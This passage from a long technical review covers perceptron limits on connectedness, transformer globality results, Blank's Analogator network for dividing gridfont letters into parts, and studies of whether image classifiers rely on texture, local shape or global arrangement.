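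- If both strokes move to the bottom bar, the top bar is loose and the figure is disconnected.

Let S be the weighted sum minus the threshold for the first figure. Moving the left stroke changes the sum by some amount a, and moving the right stroke changes it by b. The bars are much longer than the diameter limit, so no φᵢ depends on both ends, and moving both strokes changes the sum by exactly a + b. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs

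S ≤ 0, S + a > 0 and S + b > 0

The first and third conditions require b to be positive. But then S + a + b is also greater than zero, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

The theorem holds only if the final step is a single threshold on a sum. A model that counted the strokes going to the top bar, and answered yes only if there was exactly one, would classify all four figures correctly. In an earlier paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) noted that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot even recognise whether a figure consists of exactly one black point. An orderless model with an unrestricted g can do this by counting black pixels. The perceptron theorem therefore cannot replace the example of the U and the rectangles, on which every possible g fails.

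Local counts can also show whether a letter that is all in one piece has a closed bowl. Minsky and Papert used a relation due to Euler, in which the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes equals the number of black squares, minus the number of adjacent pairs, plus the number of two-by-two black blocks. Letter 1 has 30 black squares, 30 adjacent pairs and no such blocks, which gives zero, as expected for one piece with one hole. But the counts don't show which strokes form the bowl, and solving a letter-part analogy requires knowing that.

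Allowing the functions to use distant points helps less with connectedness than with the two letters. Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron for connectedness on a 100-by-100 grid that wraps round at the edges needs functions that each depend on many hundreds of points. Their procedure for tracing a figure's boundaries one step at a time needs only about 27 bits of working memory on an ordinary grid of that size. Connectedness is much easier to compute in many small steps than by weighing all the evidence at once.

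### What a network can represent but may not learn

Deep networks can take such steps, so the perceptron theorem does not apply to them, but they may still fail to learn a task that they could represent. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies when this happens to transformers trained from scratch on sequences of tokens, the units into which a transformer's input is divided. It defines the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, provide a useful amount of information about the answer. Information here means mutual information, which is zero if knowing the tokens and the counts does not improve a guess at the answer. The counts ignore order, so the globality degree measures how many tokens in known positions a model needs in addition to them.

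In the main example, a list of connections forms either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, and the task is to decide whether two marked points are in the same ring. Any n − 1 connections are statistically the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. When n was 7 or more, a transformer with 10 million adjustable weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples.

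Abbe and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved one direction for a related task with either one ring or three. On that task, a randomly initialised transformer trained by gradient descent does no better than guessing if its size and training time grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The theorem concerns only training, and a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input size can still represent a solution.

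Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to images in *Chain-of-Sketch*. They define the globality degree as the smallest number k of patches whose mutual information with the answer is at least α. They expect the difficulty of learning to grow roughly as nᵏ/α for an image of n patches. With the usual 196 patches, nᵏ is 196 if one patch is enough and about 57 trillion if the task needs six. They leave out the count of patches because they assume that large patches from a typical image fit together in only one way, so the count would in principle contain the whole image.

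A task can depend on every part of an image without being global in this sense. In one test, Lotfi and colleagues used grids of small pictures of cars and planes, with a digit that indicated which row to examine. In one version, a vision transformer had to determine whether the first kind of object in the row was in the majority. It learned to do this, because even a single picture makes one answer more likely. In another version, it had to determine whether the number of such objects was odd or even. It failed to learn this, because any one unseen picture can reverse the answer, so the others provide no information without it.

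The researchers also drew rings, tangled strings and mazes, and generated a million training images for each task. Vision transformers with between 22 million and 632 million parameters did no better than chance when they had to learn the answer directly. In a separate test, the researchers took a transformer already trained extensively on other images and compared its performance on the ring task and on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, while hiding random patches during both training and testing. It still classified photographs well with 90% of the patches hidden, but could not learn to distinguish one ring of 12 points from two rings of six once 30% were hidden. This difference is very large, although part of it arises because hiding patches also breaks the lines between the points.

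Training the networks to draw intermediate steps made most of these tasks learnable. For the rings, the network had to colour the ring that passes through the rightmost point as well as give the answer. Lotfi and colleagues trained it only on finished drawings, yet it first learned to colour the starting point, then its neighbours, and then points further along. Another version drew a few steps at a time, using only the previous drawing to produce the next. It worked with smaller networks and did better on harder examples. After training on easier mazes, it was right on 99.8% of harder ones, compared with 54.4% for the network that drew the whole solution at once. A simple local rule can solve a global problem if the network applies it enough times, as with the copying step that carries information along the bar of an *a*.

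Finding the parts of an *a* is easy by this measure. For the two blocky letters, a single patch containing row 4, column 7 is enough to determine which part the shared bar belongs to, so the globality degree is 1. In a varied set of letters, no single patch is always enough, but many patches make one answer more likely, and so does position. The globality results give no reason to expect that a network with a wide enough view would have trouble learning letter parts. The greater risk is that it learns a shortcut from these partial cues.

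## What did networks trained on letter parts learn?

Analogator could use the whole letter because each of its hidden units, the units between input and output, was connected to every pixel. The proofs about small windows therefore do not apply to it, and its errors give some indication of which cues a network learns when it is not restricted to local ones.

### One letter in 229 styles

None of the 229 a's reached the top four or bottom four rows of the 25-row grid, so Blank dropped those rows and kept 17 rows of nine squares, or 153 pixels per letter. His hand-drawn division into brim and body follows the strokes and not a fixed height. One letter from the set appears with its parts in ConX's *Gridfonts*, a later programming notebook that uses the same data. Here I marks the brim, O the body and B the square that belongs to both:

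```
....BOOOO
...IO...O
..I.O...O
.I..O...O
I...O...O
...O...O.
..O...O..
.O...O...
OOOOO....
```

The brim of this *a* is a diagonal that hangs from the top left corner of the body. The body is as tall as the whole letter, so a rule that assigned the top of the figure to the brim would fail here.

Blank turned the letters into analogies by using each one as a source, with one part marked, and pairing it with three others picked at random as targets. He did this once with the brims marked and once with the bodies marked, which gave 229 × 3 × 2 = 1,374 pairs. Despite their number, the pairs have limited variety, because they reuse the same 229 letters and the marked part is always either the brim or the body.

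### How Analogator processed a pair

The network had two groups of 153 input units, 153 hidden units and two groups of 153 output units. One output group was for the figure, Blank's term for the selected part, and the other was for the ground, the rest of the letter. Each pair took two steps:

1. The first input group received the source letter and the second received its marked part. The network had to output the marked part as the figure and the rest of the letter as the ground.
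2. The target letter replaced the source letter in the first input group, and a copy of the 153 hidden activations from step 1 replaced the marked part in the second. The network had to output the matching part of the target as the figure and the rest as the ground.

Backpropagation adjusted the weights after each step. The copying came from Elman's simple recurrent network, which Blank had already adapted for scenes of coloured shapes. Because both letters enter through the same units, what the network learns about dividing a source letter can also help it divide a target.

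Step 1 is easy because the input already contains the marked part, and the ground is the rest. The analogy happens in step 2, where no part of the target is marked and only the copied activations indicate which part to find.

But as Blank pointed out, the network only had to register whether the marked part of the source letter was a brim or a body. He checked this with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first direction alone cleanly separated the hidden activations for marked brims from those for marked bodies. In the tests on new letters, the source was always the same typical *a*. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the network could divide an unfamiliar *a* into two known parts, and hardly tested whether it could use one letter to interpret another.

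### What 133 errors amount to

Blank rounded every output to 0 or 1 and stopped training once 99% of the outputs were correct. For comparison, he trained an ordinary feed-forward network. It received the source letter, its marked part and the target all at once, and had to output only the target's two parts. He then drew ten new a's and posed two problems with each, one for the brim and one for the body.

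The last column of the table gives the score of a hypothetical network that leaves every output off. The percentages count all of Analogator's errors as errors on the target letter, where Blank found almost all of them.

| | Analogator | Feed-forward network | All outputs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 17 | 20 | – |
| Average passes through the training pairs | 6.71 | 96.70 | – |
| Pixel errors on 20 new problems | 133.00 | 170.85 | about 680 |
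| Errors per problem | 6.65 | 8.54 | about 34 |
| Target outputs correct | 97.8% | 97.2% | 89% |

A score of 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because most outputs should be off. The new letters have 34 black squares on average, and the two output groups have 306 units in total, so the imaginary network that leaves every unit off is right about 272 times out of 306. Analogator made roughly a fifth as many errors as that network, but six or seven errors per problem are still a large share of a letter with 34 black squares, as Blank acknowledged. A square assigned to the wrong part counts as two errors, because it is missing from one output group and present in the other. An average problem could therefore involve three or four misplaced squares, or six or seven that are missing or extra.

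The comparison also depends on when Blank stopped training. Analogator had 612 outputs per pair over the two steps, so a score of 99% still allowed about six errors on each training pair, almost as many as it made on each new problem. Longer training might have reduced both kinds of error. The feed-forward network fitted the training pairs more closely but generalised worse. It had 306 outputs, so the same criterion allowed about three errors per training pair, but it made 8.54 on each new problem.

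The result is consistent with Blank's argument that sharing units between the source and the target makes generalisation easier. But Analogator also had a fifth fewer weights and had extra training in separating figure from ground in step 1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

### Three letters that differ by one segment

Most impressively, Analogator correctly divided three of the new letters, which differ from one another by only one segment but have brims that end in very different places.

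A single segment can matter this much because, in Blank's labels, the brim often continues until it meets the body. If the bar at the top of the bowl stops short of the right-hand stroke, that stroke can count as brim down to the bottom of the letter. Adding a segment that closes the gap ends the brim at the new junction, so the stroke below it counts as body. The segment may add only three black squares, because its two ends are already black.

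A position lookup could not have divided all three correctly, so Analogator's labels for some squares must have depended on other squares, though not necessarily on the whole letter. One pixel in the gap may be enough to show where the brim ends, and because the letters never move on the grid, that pixel is always in the same place. Blank also chose these examples to illustrate success, and the output for some other letters was badly scrambled.

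The ten new letters also included the two blocky a's. Blank reported only the total number of errors, 133, so his results do not show whether the network labeled their shared bar correctly in both. Mislabeling it in one letter would add about 30 errors over that letter's two problems, so the total does not rule this out.

### What changed when the letters moved

Blank suspected that the letters' fixed positions made them easy to learn but hard to generalise from, so he built a second training set. The source was always the typical *a* in its usual position, while each target appeared at nine heights, from four rows above its normal position to four rows below. With two parts to mark, this gave 229 × 2 × 9 = 4,122 pairs.

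Training on moving letters did not significantly improve accuracy on new letters, but it changed the errors. Networks trained on fixed letters tended to activate pixels that were often black in the training letters, even where the new letter had no stroke. In one of Blank's examples, such a network reproduced the source letter perfectly but scattered stray pixels over both parts of the target. Networks trained on moving letters did this much less. In an example from midway through training, one of them marked a piece of the body that was shaped like the brim instead of the brim itself. Blank thought the networks trained on fixed letters could hardly have made this mistake, because the brims in their training letters were almost never that low on the grid.

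This is an early sign of shortcut learning. Like the star and moon network, the networks trained on fixed letters seem to have learned a rule about location, which becomes unreliable when the letters move. Moving a letter does not change the shape of its strokes, and the later network's error suggests that it had begun to rely on shape.

But the shape of a stroke does not determine its part either, as the blocky a's show. If Blank's example is typical, the network learned to use a different local cue rather than the whole figure.

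The evidence for this is weak. Blank illustrated each kind of error with a single example and gave no counts, and the confusion between similar strokes came from a network that was only partly trained. Blank did not report a more direct test, such as training a network on letters in a fixed position and testing it on the same letters moved up or down. Moving the letters also made the task harder, because a network of the same size had to learn each stroke separately at nine heights, so the lack of improvement does not mean that learning about shape was useless.

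Blank's experiments with coloured shapes allow a cleaner comparison, because the rule stayed the same while the positions changed. Each scene contained three objects. The marked object in the source scene differed from the other two in either colour or shape, and the network had to find the object in the target scene that differed in the same way. When the objects were always near the corners, the network solved all 150 new problems. When they could be anywhere in a seven-by-seven scene, it took hundreds of passes to learn the training problems and never solved more than 95% of new ones.

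Blank thought Analogator's most serious limitation was probably its lack of an attention mechanism, which he blamed for its trouble with changes of position. He suggested handling other changes, such as rotation, by building the invariance into the network, as Fukushima had done in the Neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

Robert Goldstone, a member of Blank's doctoral committee, asked whether Analogator was doing anything more than generalising from similar examples. Blank largely agreed that it was not, saying he thought the network turned problems about relations into judgments about the similarity of features. He thought only tests on larger problems could show whether this was a weakness or a strength. Its errors on letters suggest a weakness, because strokes with similar features can have different roles.

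### Later attempts with the same letters

The ConX notebook drops the analogy and trains a small network to divide each *a* into brim and body. The first layer has two filters of two by two pixels, and the next has 50 units connected to every position in the first, so the network can also combine evidence from the whole letter. The notebook uses 219 of the letters for training and holds out ten for testing. Its scoring is much stricter than Blank's, since a part counts as correct only if all 153 outputs for that part are close to the right values.

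After 1,000 passes, the network got 83% of the bodies and 74% of the brims right in the training letters, but only four bodies and five brims in the ten test letters. In an earlier version of the notebook, Conx's *Gridfonts*, one run of the same network got four of each right. These figures are very rough, with only ten test letters, but they suggest that dividing a whole letter without error is much harder than getting most of its pixels right.

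Barnes (2009) tried to rebuild Analogator. The version trained on fixed letters learned only part of the task and did worse than Blank's. The version trained on letters at different heights did not develop the abstract representations Barnes was looking for. Barnes thought the algorithm was right but the settings needed adjustment, so this was an unfinished reconstruction rather than a failed replication.

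All of these networks learned a single letter, divided into parts by one person, in fonts drawn mostly by one designer. Blank did not compare Analogator's answers with people's, so some of its errors may be on squares where readers would also disagree about the boundary. The results illustrate how a small network can go wrong, but they cannot establish how often larger networks rely on local cues.

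### A network that drew the missing letters of a font

Six years before Blank's dissertation, Grebert, Stork and colleagues trained a network to draw the missing letters of a gridfont from the letters it was given (*Network generalization for production*, 1991). The input was the name of a letter and the name of a font, and the output had one unit for each of the 56 segments, the same coding that Netrec used for its input. The researchers trained the network on 144 examples: all 26 letters of five fonts and 14 letters of a sixth, Hunt Four. After about 10,000 passes it reproduced these almost perfectly, and the researchers then had it draw the other 12 letters of Hunt Four.

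The researchers judged that every new letter except the *z* was easy to recognise and that several had the diamond-shaped loop typical of the font. They even considered the network's *w* truer to the style than Hofstadter's original. But Hofstadter's group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, complained in its *Letter Spirit* report of odd extra jogs in the letters and pointed out that the 14 training letters already contained nearly all the key features of the font's style. Both groups judged the letters by eye, and neither reported asking other readers to identify them.

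Grebert and colleagues designed their network around a view of distant strokes that is almost the opposite of Blank's. They divided the hidden units among the regions of the grid. For example, four units for letter identity and four for font connected only to the 18 segments at the top of the grid. They wanted to prevent the network from learning meaningless correlations between strokes that are far apart, which they expected to cause trouble only when the training set is small.

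Blank's argument does not conflict with this. With only five or six examples of each letter, many relations between distant strokes are coincidences, and a network cannot distinguish them from the useful ones. Grebert and colleagues found that a standard three-layer network drew illegible letters, but that network also lacked the separate units for letter and font, so its failure does not show how much the restricted connections helped.

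The restriction may also have caused an error. The network drew a *g* with a detached descender, although the descender was attached in every *g* it had trained on. Since no hidden unit had connections to segments in more than one region, separate groups of units drew the upper and lower parts of the letter, and nothing in the design ensured that the strokes would meet. Grebert and colleagues blamed the small training set. They estimated that an average adult has seen perhaps a million distinct examples of each letter, almost none of them a *g* in two pieces.

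## Do image classifiers rely on local patterns?

Convolutional networks trained on photographs rely heavily on local patterns, but researchers disagree about whether those patterns are mainly textures or small pieces of shape. A photograph of a cat contains fur, ears, a whole outline and often background objects such as a sofa, and any of these may be enough to identify the animal. Researchers therefore can't tell from high accuracy alone which cue a network uses. To find out, they have to restrict the network's input, put two cues in conflict, or remove one cue and measure how much accuracy falls.

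### Classifying photographs from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, by replacing most of its three-by-three filters with filters one pixel wide, which do not enlarge the receptive field. The resulting networks, called BagNets, have receptive fields only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet is an orderless model of the simplest kind. It scores every patch of this size for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, averages the scores over the image and picks the category with the highest average.

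A 33-pixel patch covers only about 2% of an image 224 pixels wide, yet the BagNet with patches of this size included the correct category in its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that began the rise of deep learning in object recognition. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

The most influential patches help explain this success. The BagNets often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognised flamingos by their beaks and typewriters by their keys. Only some of these cues are textures, since a beak is a small shape and the fingers are not part of the fish.

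BagNets show that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but ordinary networks might still use more. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested whether several ordinary networks also rely on local evidence. If a network merely adds up evidence from separate regions, masking several regions at once should lower its score by the sum of the losses from masking each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, when the regions were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks deviated more from this sum, so they combined information from distant regions more.

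The researchers also used the BagNets' scores to choose which parts of a photograph to mask. After they masked 100 squares of eight by eight pixels, at most an eighth of the image, the average probability that a network gave to its original answer was 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.37 for a ResNet with 152 layers. The BagNets' scores located important regions better than several standard methods that had full access to the network under test. Ordinary networks and BagNets evidently use many of the same regions, although the deeper networks depend on them less.

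A third test used the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues to scramble photographs. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. But the method works by matching the responses of a VGG network, which gives VGG networks an advantage over people. The method also fails for ResNets, so this result provides little evidence about them.

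### Jagged outlines and rearranged parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, separated local from global shape more directly. They chose six black silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local outline. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge.

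| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth outline |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct label among its five best guesses | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, after one second of viewing | 28% | 92% |
| People, with unlimited viewing | 37% | 97% |

The reversal is striking, but it comes from only six silhouettes. Rearranging the parts also affected the network somewhat, since the probability of the correct label was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The sawtooth edge removed local shape but also added a misleading local cue, as VGG-19 often labeled the jagged figures as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. A network that used both local and global shape could fail this test if the jagged edge outweighed the global shape.

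In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. The model gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 images, and a lower one for 17. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggested that tools and instruments often have distinctive local features, such as the claw of a hammer, whereas animals differ more in their overall proportions.

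### How cue-conflict images work

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, turned this kind of conflict into a standard test. They used style transfer to combine photographs of objects on white backgrounds with pictures of textures. Style transfer adjusts an image until its Gram matrices match those of the texture picture, while keeping the network's responses to the image similar to its responses to the object photograph. One resulting image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and an ordinary ResNet-50 labeled it an Indian elephant.

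The researchers made 1,280 such images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and car. They used only source pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked for the object they saw and did not mention shape or texture. The score, called shape bias, is

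shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither category do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, another early network called GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

"Texture" has a broad meaning in this test. For animals, the texture pictures usually show skin or fur, but for manufactured objects they often show many copies of the object side by side. A picture of many bottles contains whole bottles, so a network that labels it "bottle" may have recognised the shape of one small bottle.

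### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether ResNet-50 could learn to rely less on texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the category. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that the network could not benefit from training and test images being made the same way. Training on the repainted images, known as Stylized-ImageNet, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

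Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on both collections. The table shows the percentage of images whose correct category was among the top five predictions.

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

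The BagNets lost far more accuracy than ResNet-50 on stylised images, so a wider view helps to classify them. Some local cues remain, because the BagNet with 33-pixel patches still classified nearly half of the stylised images correctly. ResNet-50 scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs after training only on stylised ones, but 16.4% on stylised images after training only on ordinary photographs. A network trained on both and then briefly retrained on photographs slightly outperformed the standard one on ImageNet.

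The architecture stayed the same, so the original preference for texture cannot be a fixed property of ResNet-50. But a network can have a higher shape bias without having learned to use the arrangement of a whole object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that stylised training made little or no difference to the Configural Shape Score, a measure of whether a network can recognise different objects built from the same patches.

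### Why a relative score can mislead

Shape bias can rise without any improvement in shape recognition. If a network gives the shape answer for 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture answer for 60%, its shape bias is 25%. If further training cuts its texture answers to 5% while its shape answers stay at 20%, its shape bias rises to 80%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

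The score also depends on which answers the researcher allows. A network may rate "rabbit" highest and "cat" second for an image with the shape of a cat. If the test allows only a few categories and "rabbit" is not among them, the network appears to have recognised the cat. Kim and colleagues calculated that, with all ImageNet labels allowed, convolutional networks identified the shape in cue-conflict images 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. Restricting the labels raised these averages to 20% and 30%. These averages imply that the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers rose from about 16% to 40% for the same networks and images.

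*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised three objections to the images and the experiment. The transferred textures contain colour and local shapes. The textures also cover the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence has far more texture to count. People answered by clicking on icons showing the categories' silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

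Kim and colleagues' study of 88 people suggests another reason for the high human score. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict collection but only 0.29 for the textures. People who cannot tell what a texture comes from cannot give the texture answer, which may inflate the human shape bias somewhat. This does not explain why the networks so often gave the texture answer.

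### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also objected to using cue-conflict images to measure what a network relies on. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict but still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. The researchers therefore distinguished preference, which is the cue a network follows in a conflict, from reliance, which is how much accuracy it loses without a cue.

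They altered 800 photographs from 16 categories in four ways. They cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, and did the same with a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people classified the same images by clicking on words instead of icons. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each kept.

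| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, while shuffling 36 squares of the image reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training greatly reduced this dependence in ResNet-50, but EfficientNet and some other convolutional networks still had it. The results for CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, were closest to people's. Networks trained on medical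 images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

These results conflict less with BagNets than the paper's title suggests. The 36 squares are each about 37 pixels wide, so only about 3% of 33-pixel windows fit inside a single square. Shuffling would therefore change nearly all of the evidence a BagNet with 33-pixel patches uses, even though it ignores how the patches are arranged. With nine squares, over 40% of the windows stay intact. A network that uses patches of roughly this size might therefore lose a lot of accuracy with 36 squares and only a little with nine. The nine-square test is also weak evidence about global shape, since people kept 97% of their accuracy in it.

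The comparison between texture and shape has another weakness, because the alterations differ in strength. An alteration that destroys more information about the category will reduce accuracy more, whichever cue a network relies on. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this difference.

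Jiang and colleagues described every image by a fixed set of measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They then defined the damage done by an alteration as

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues compared blur, which reduces texture, with a smooth warping of the image, which distorts shape. When both damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur. They concluded that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

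This correction also has problems. Blur weakens fine edges as well as textures, so the networks may have lost local shape too. Warping bends an object but, unlike shuffling, keeps its parts next to the same neighbours. The damage measure also used the same 800 original images both to define the directions that separate the categories and to score their separation. With up to 512 dimensions for 800 images, some of that separation is probably coincidental, so an alteration could reduce it without removing much useful information.

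Burgert and colleagues have good evidence that cue-conflict images exaggerate the importance of texture in ordinary recognition, and Jiang and colleagues have shown that unmatched alterations to texture and shape cannot show which cue matters more. It is better established that standard convolutional networks need patterns some tens of pixels wide. Whether a beak or a patch of stripes counts as texture or local shape affects what the bias is called, but neither contains the arrangement of a whole figure.

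### Rebuilding the images and the score

Kim and colleagues also compared shape with texture, but they replaced the images and the score. Their collection, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. The researchers isolated the relevant cue in each image and had people inspect the results. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

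The new score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its categories. If the correct label for image i has rank rᵢ, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. The researchers calculate this sensitivity separately for shape and texture, which shows whether a network is good at both or neither. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old cue-conflict images.

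The two collections also gave different results for adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny changes designed to fool them. On cue-conflict images, this training increased the preference for shape more than methods designed for that purpose did. On REFINED-BIAS, it had no significant effect on the preference and did not make networks more sensitive to either cue. The cue-conflict score seems to have risen without any gain in shape recognition, as a relative measure can. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training raised shape bias but not the Configural Shape Score.

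ResNet-50's texture preference of 0.49 does not prove that the network gives shape and texture equal weight in photographs. Kim and colleagues selected categories in which one cue is especially informative and tried to make the two sets similarly easy to recognise, which partly explains a score near one half. Testing how well a network recognises each cue on its own is also a poor guide to which cue it would follow if the two conflicted. Comparisons between networks are more informative because every network is tested on the same images. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, greater sensitivity to either shape or texture tended to go with higher accuracy on ImageNet.

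### Shading and three-dimensional shape

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) used computer models of objects instead of style transfer. They rendered 100 models, ten from each of ten categories, from 12 directions and with 100 different textures, which gave 120,000 images with natural shading. They also made a flat version of each image, in which the texture filled a plain silhouette. The background was black, so the texture appeared only on the object.

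The experiment covered three versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently, and two transformers. On the flat images, the average shape bias was 56%, and shading raised it to 70%. Shape accuracy rose from 35% to 46%, while texture accuracy fell from 27% to 19%, so the increase in bias came partly from better shape recognition. Only Swin, a transformer that compares patches within limited windows, favoured texture on the flat images, and it favoured shape once the images had shading.

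An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the flat images, far above the 22% that Geirhos and colleagues measured. Training on a mixture of photographs and stylised images raised the bias only to 58%. The two studies also used different categories and scoring, but the black background probably explains part of the gap, as Burgert and colleagues' objection implies. Cue-conflict results evidently depend heavily on how the researcher combines the cues.

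People were still much better than the networks at recognising shape. They were right 87% of the time when asked to name the shape in flat images and 92% with shading, but only 56% of the time when asked to name the texture of the flat images. The networks received no such instruction, but this cannot explain the difference, because none of them would have matched people even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer.

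Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% when they saw an object from an unfamiliar angle, but made no significant difference when the angle was familiar. It helped the networks more with familiar angles, raising their accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with eight for unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues inferred that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that resembles their training photographs. The result fits this account but is only indirect evidence for it, because the researchers did not examine how the networks processed shading.

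They also retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer to name shapes and ignore textures. Its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to 97.7%, so the earlier layers already contained useful information about shape that the original classifier had given too little weight. However, the training and test images showed the same 100 models, so the new layer could have succeeded by learning those particular objects.

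### Shape bias in recent models

Some newer models come much closer to people on cue-conflict images. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their very large transformer matched the human balance of shape and texture better than any earlier model. Much smaller networks can also favor shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found a shape bias of 20% to 40% in typical networks, but reached 90% with a ResNet-50 by imitating how human eyesight develops while training it on 1.5 million images. A milder version of the training reached 70%, and the resulting network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the same network trained conventionally.

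Training objectives also matter. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images, favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. Kim and colleagues tested versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, and found a significant preference for shape in all of them. On the older cue-conflict images, the OpenCLIP models had shown no consistent preference for shape.

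*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of cue-conflict images, while networks trained with language guidance shifted towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also reports a large shift towards shape, in networks whose training emphasised edges. Citing Burgert and colleagues, it describes this as a change in preference and not strictly as a reduction in reliance on texture.

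## Which networks are sensitive to the arrangement of parts?

A network that follows texture on cue-conflict images may still be able to use the arrangement of parts when nothing else distinguishes two objects. Shape bias can't show whether it can, because it measures only which cue the network follows when the two conflict. A more direct test keeps the local content of an image the same and rearranges its pieces, as in Blank's two blocky *a*'s. Convolutional networks trained to classify photographs do badly on such tests, but some vision transformers do almost as well as people.

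### Frankenstein animals

Baker and Elder (2022) cut black silhouettes of animals in half along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. Doshi and colleagues later described and criticised this method. A bear treated this way keeps its head, its legs and nearly every curve of its outline, but its two halves face opposite ways. In the study's data, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature*, Baker (2022) labelled these images "Frankenstein" to distinguish them from whole and fragmented silhouettes.

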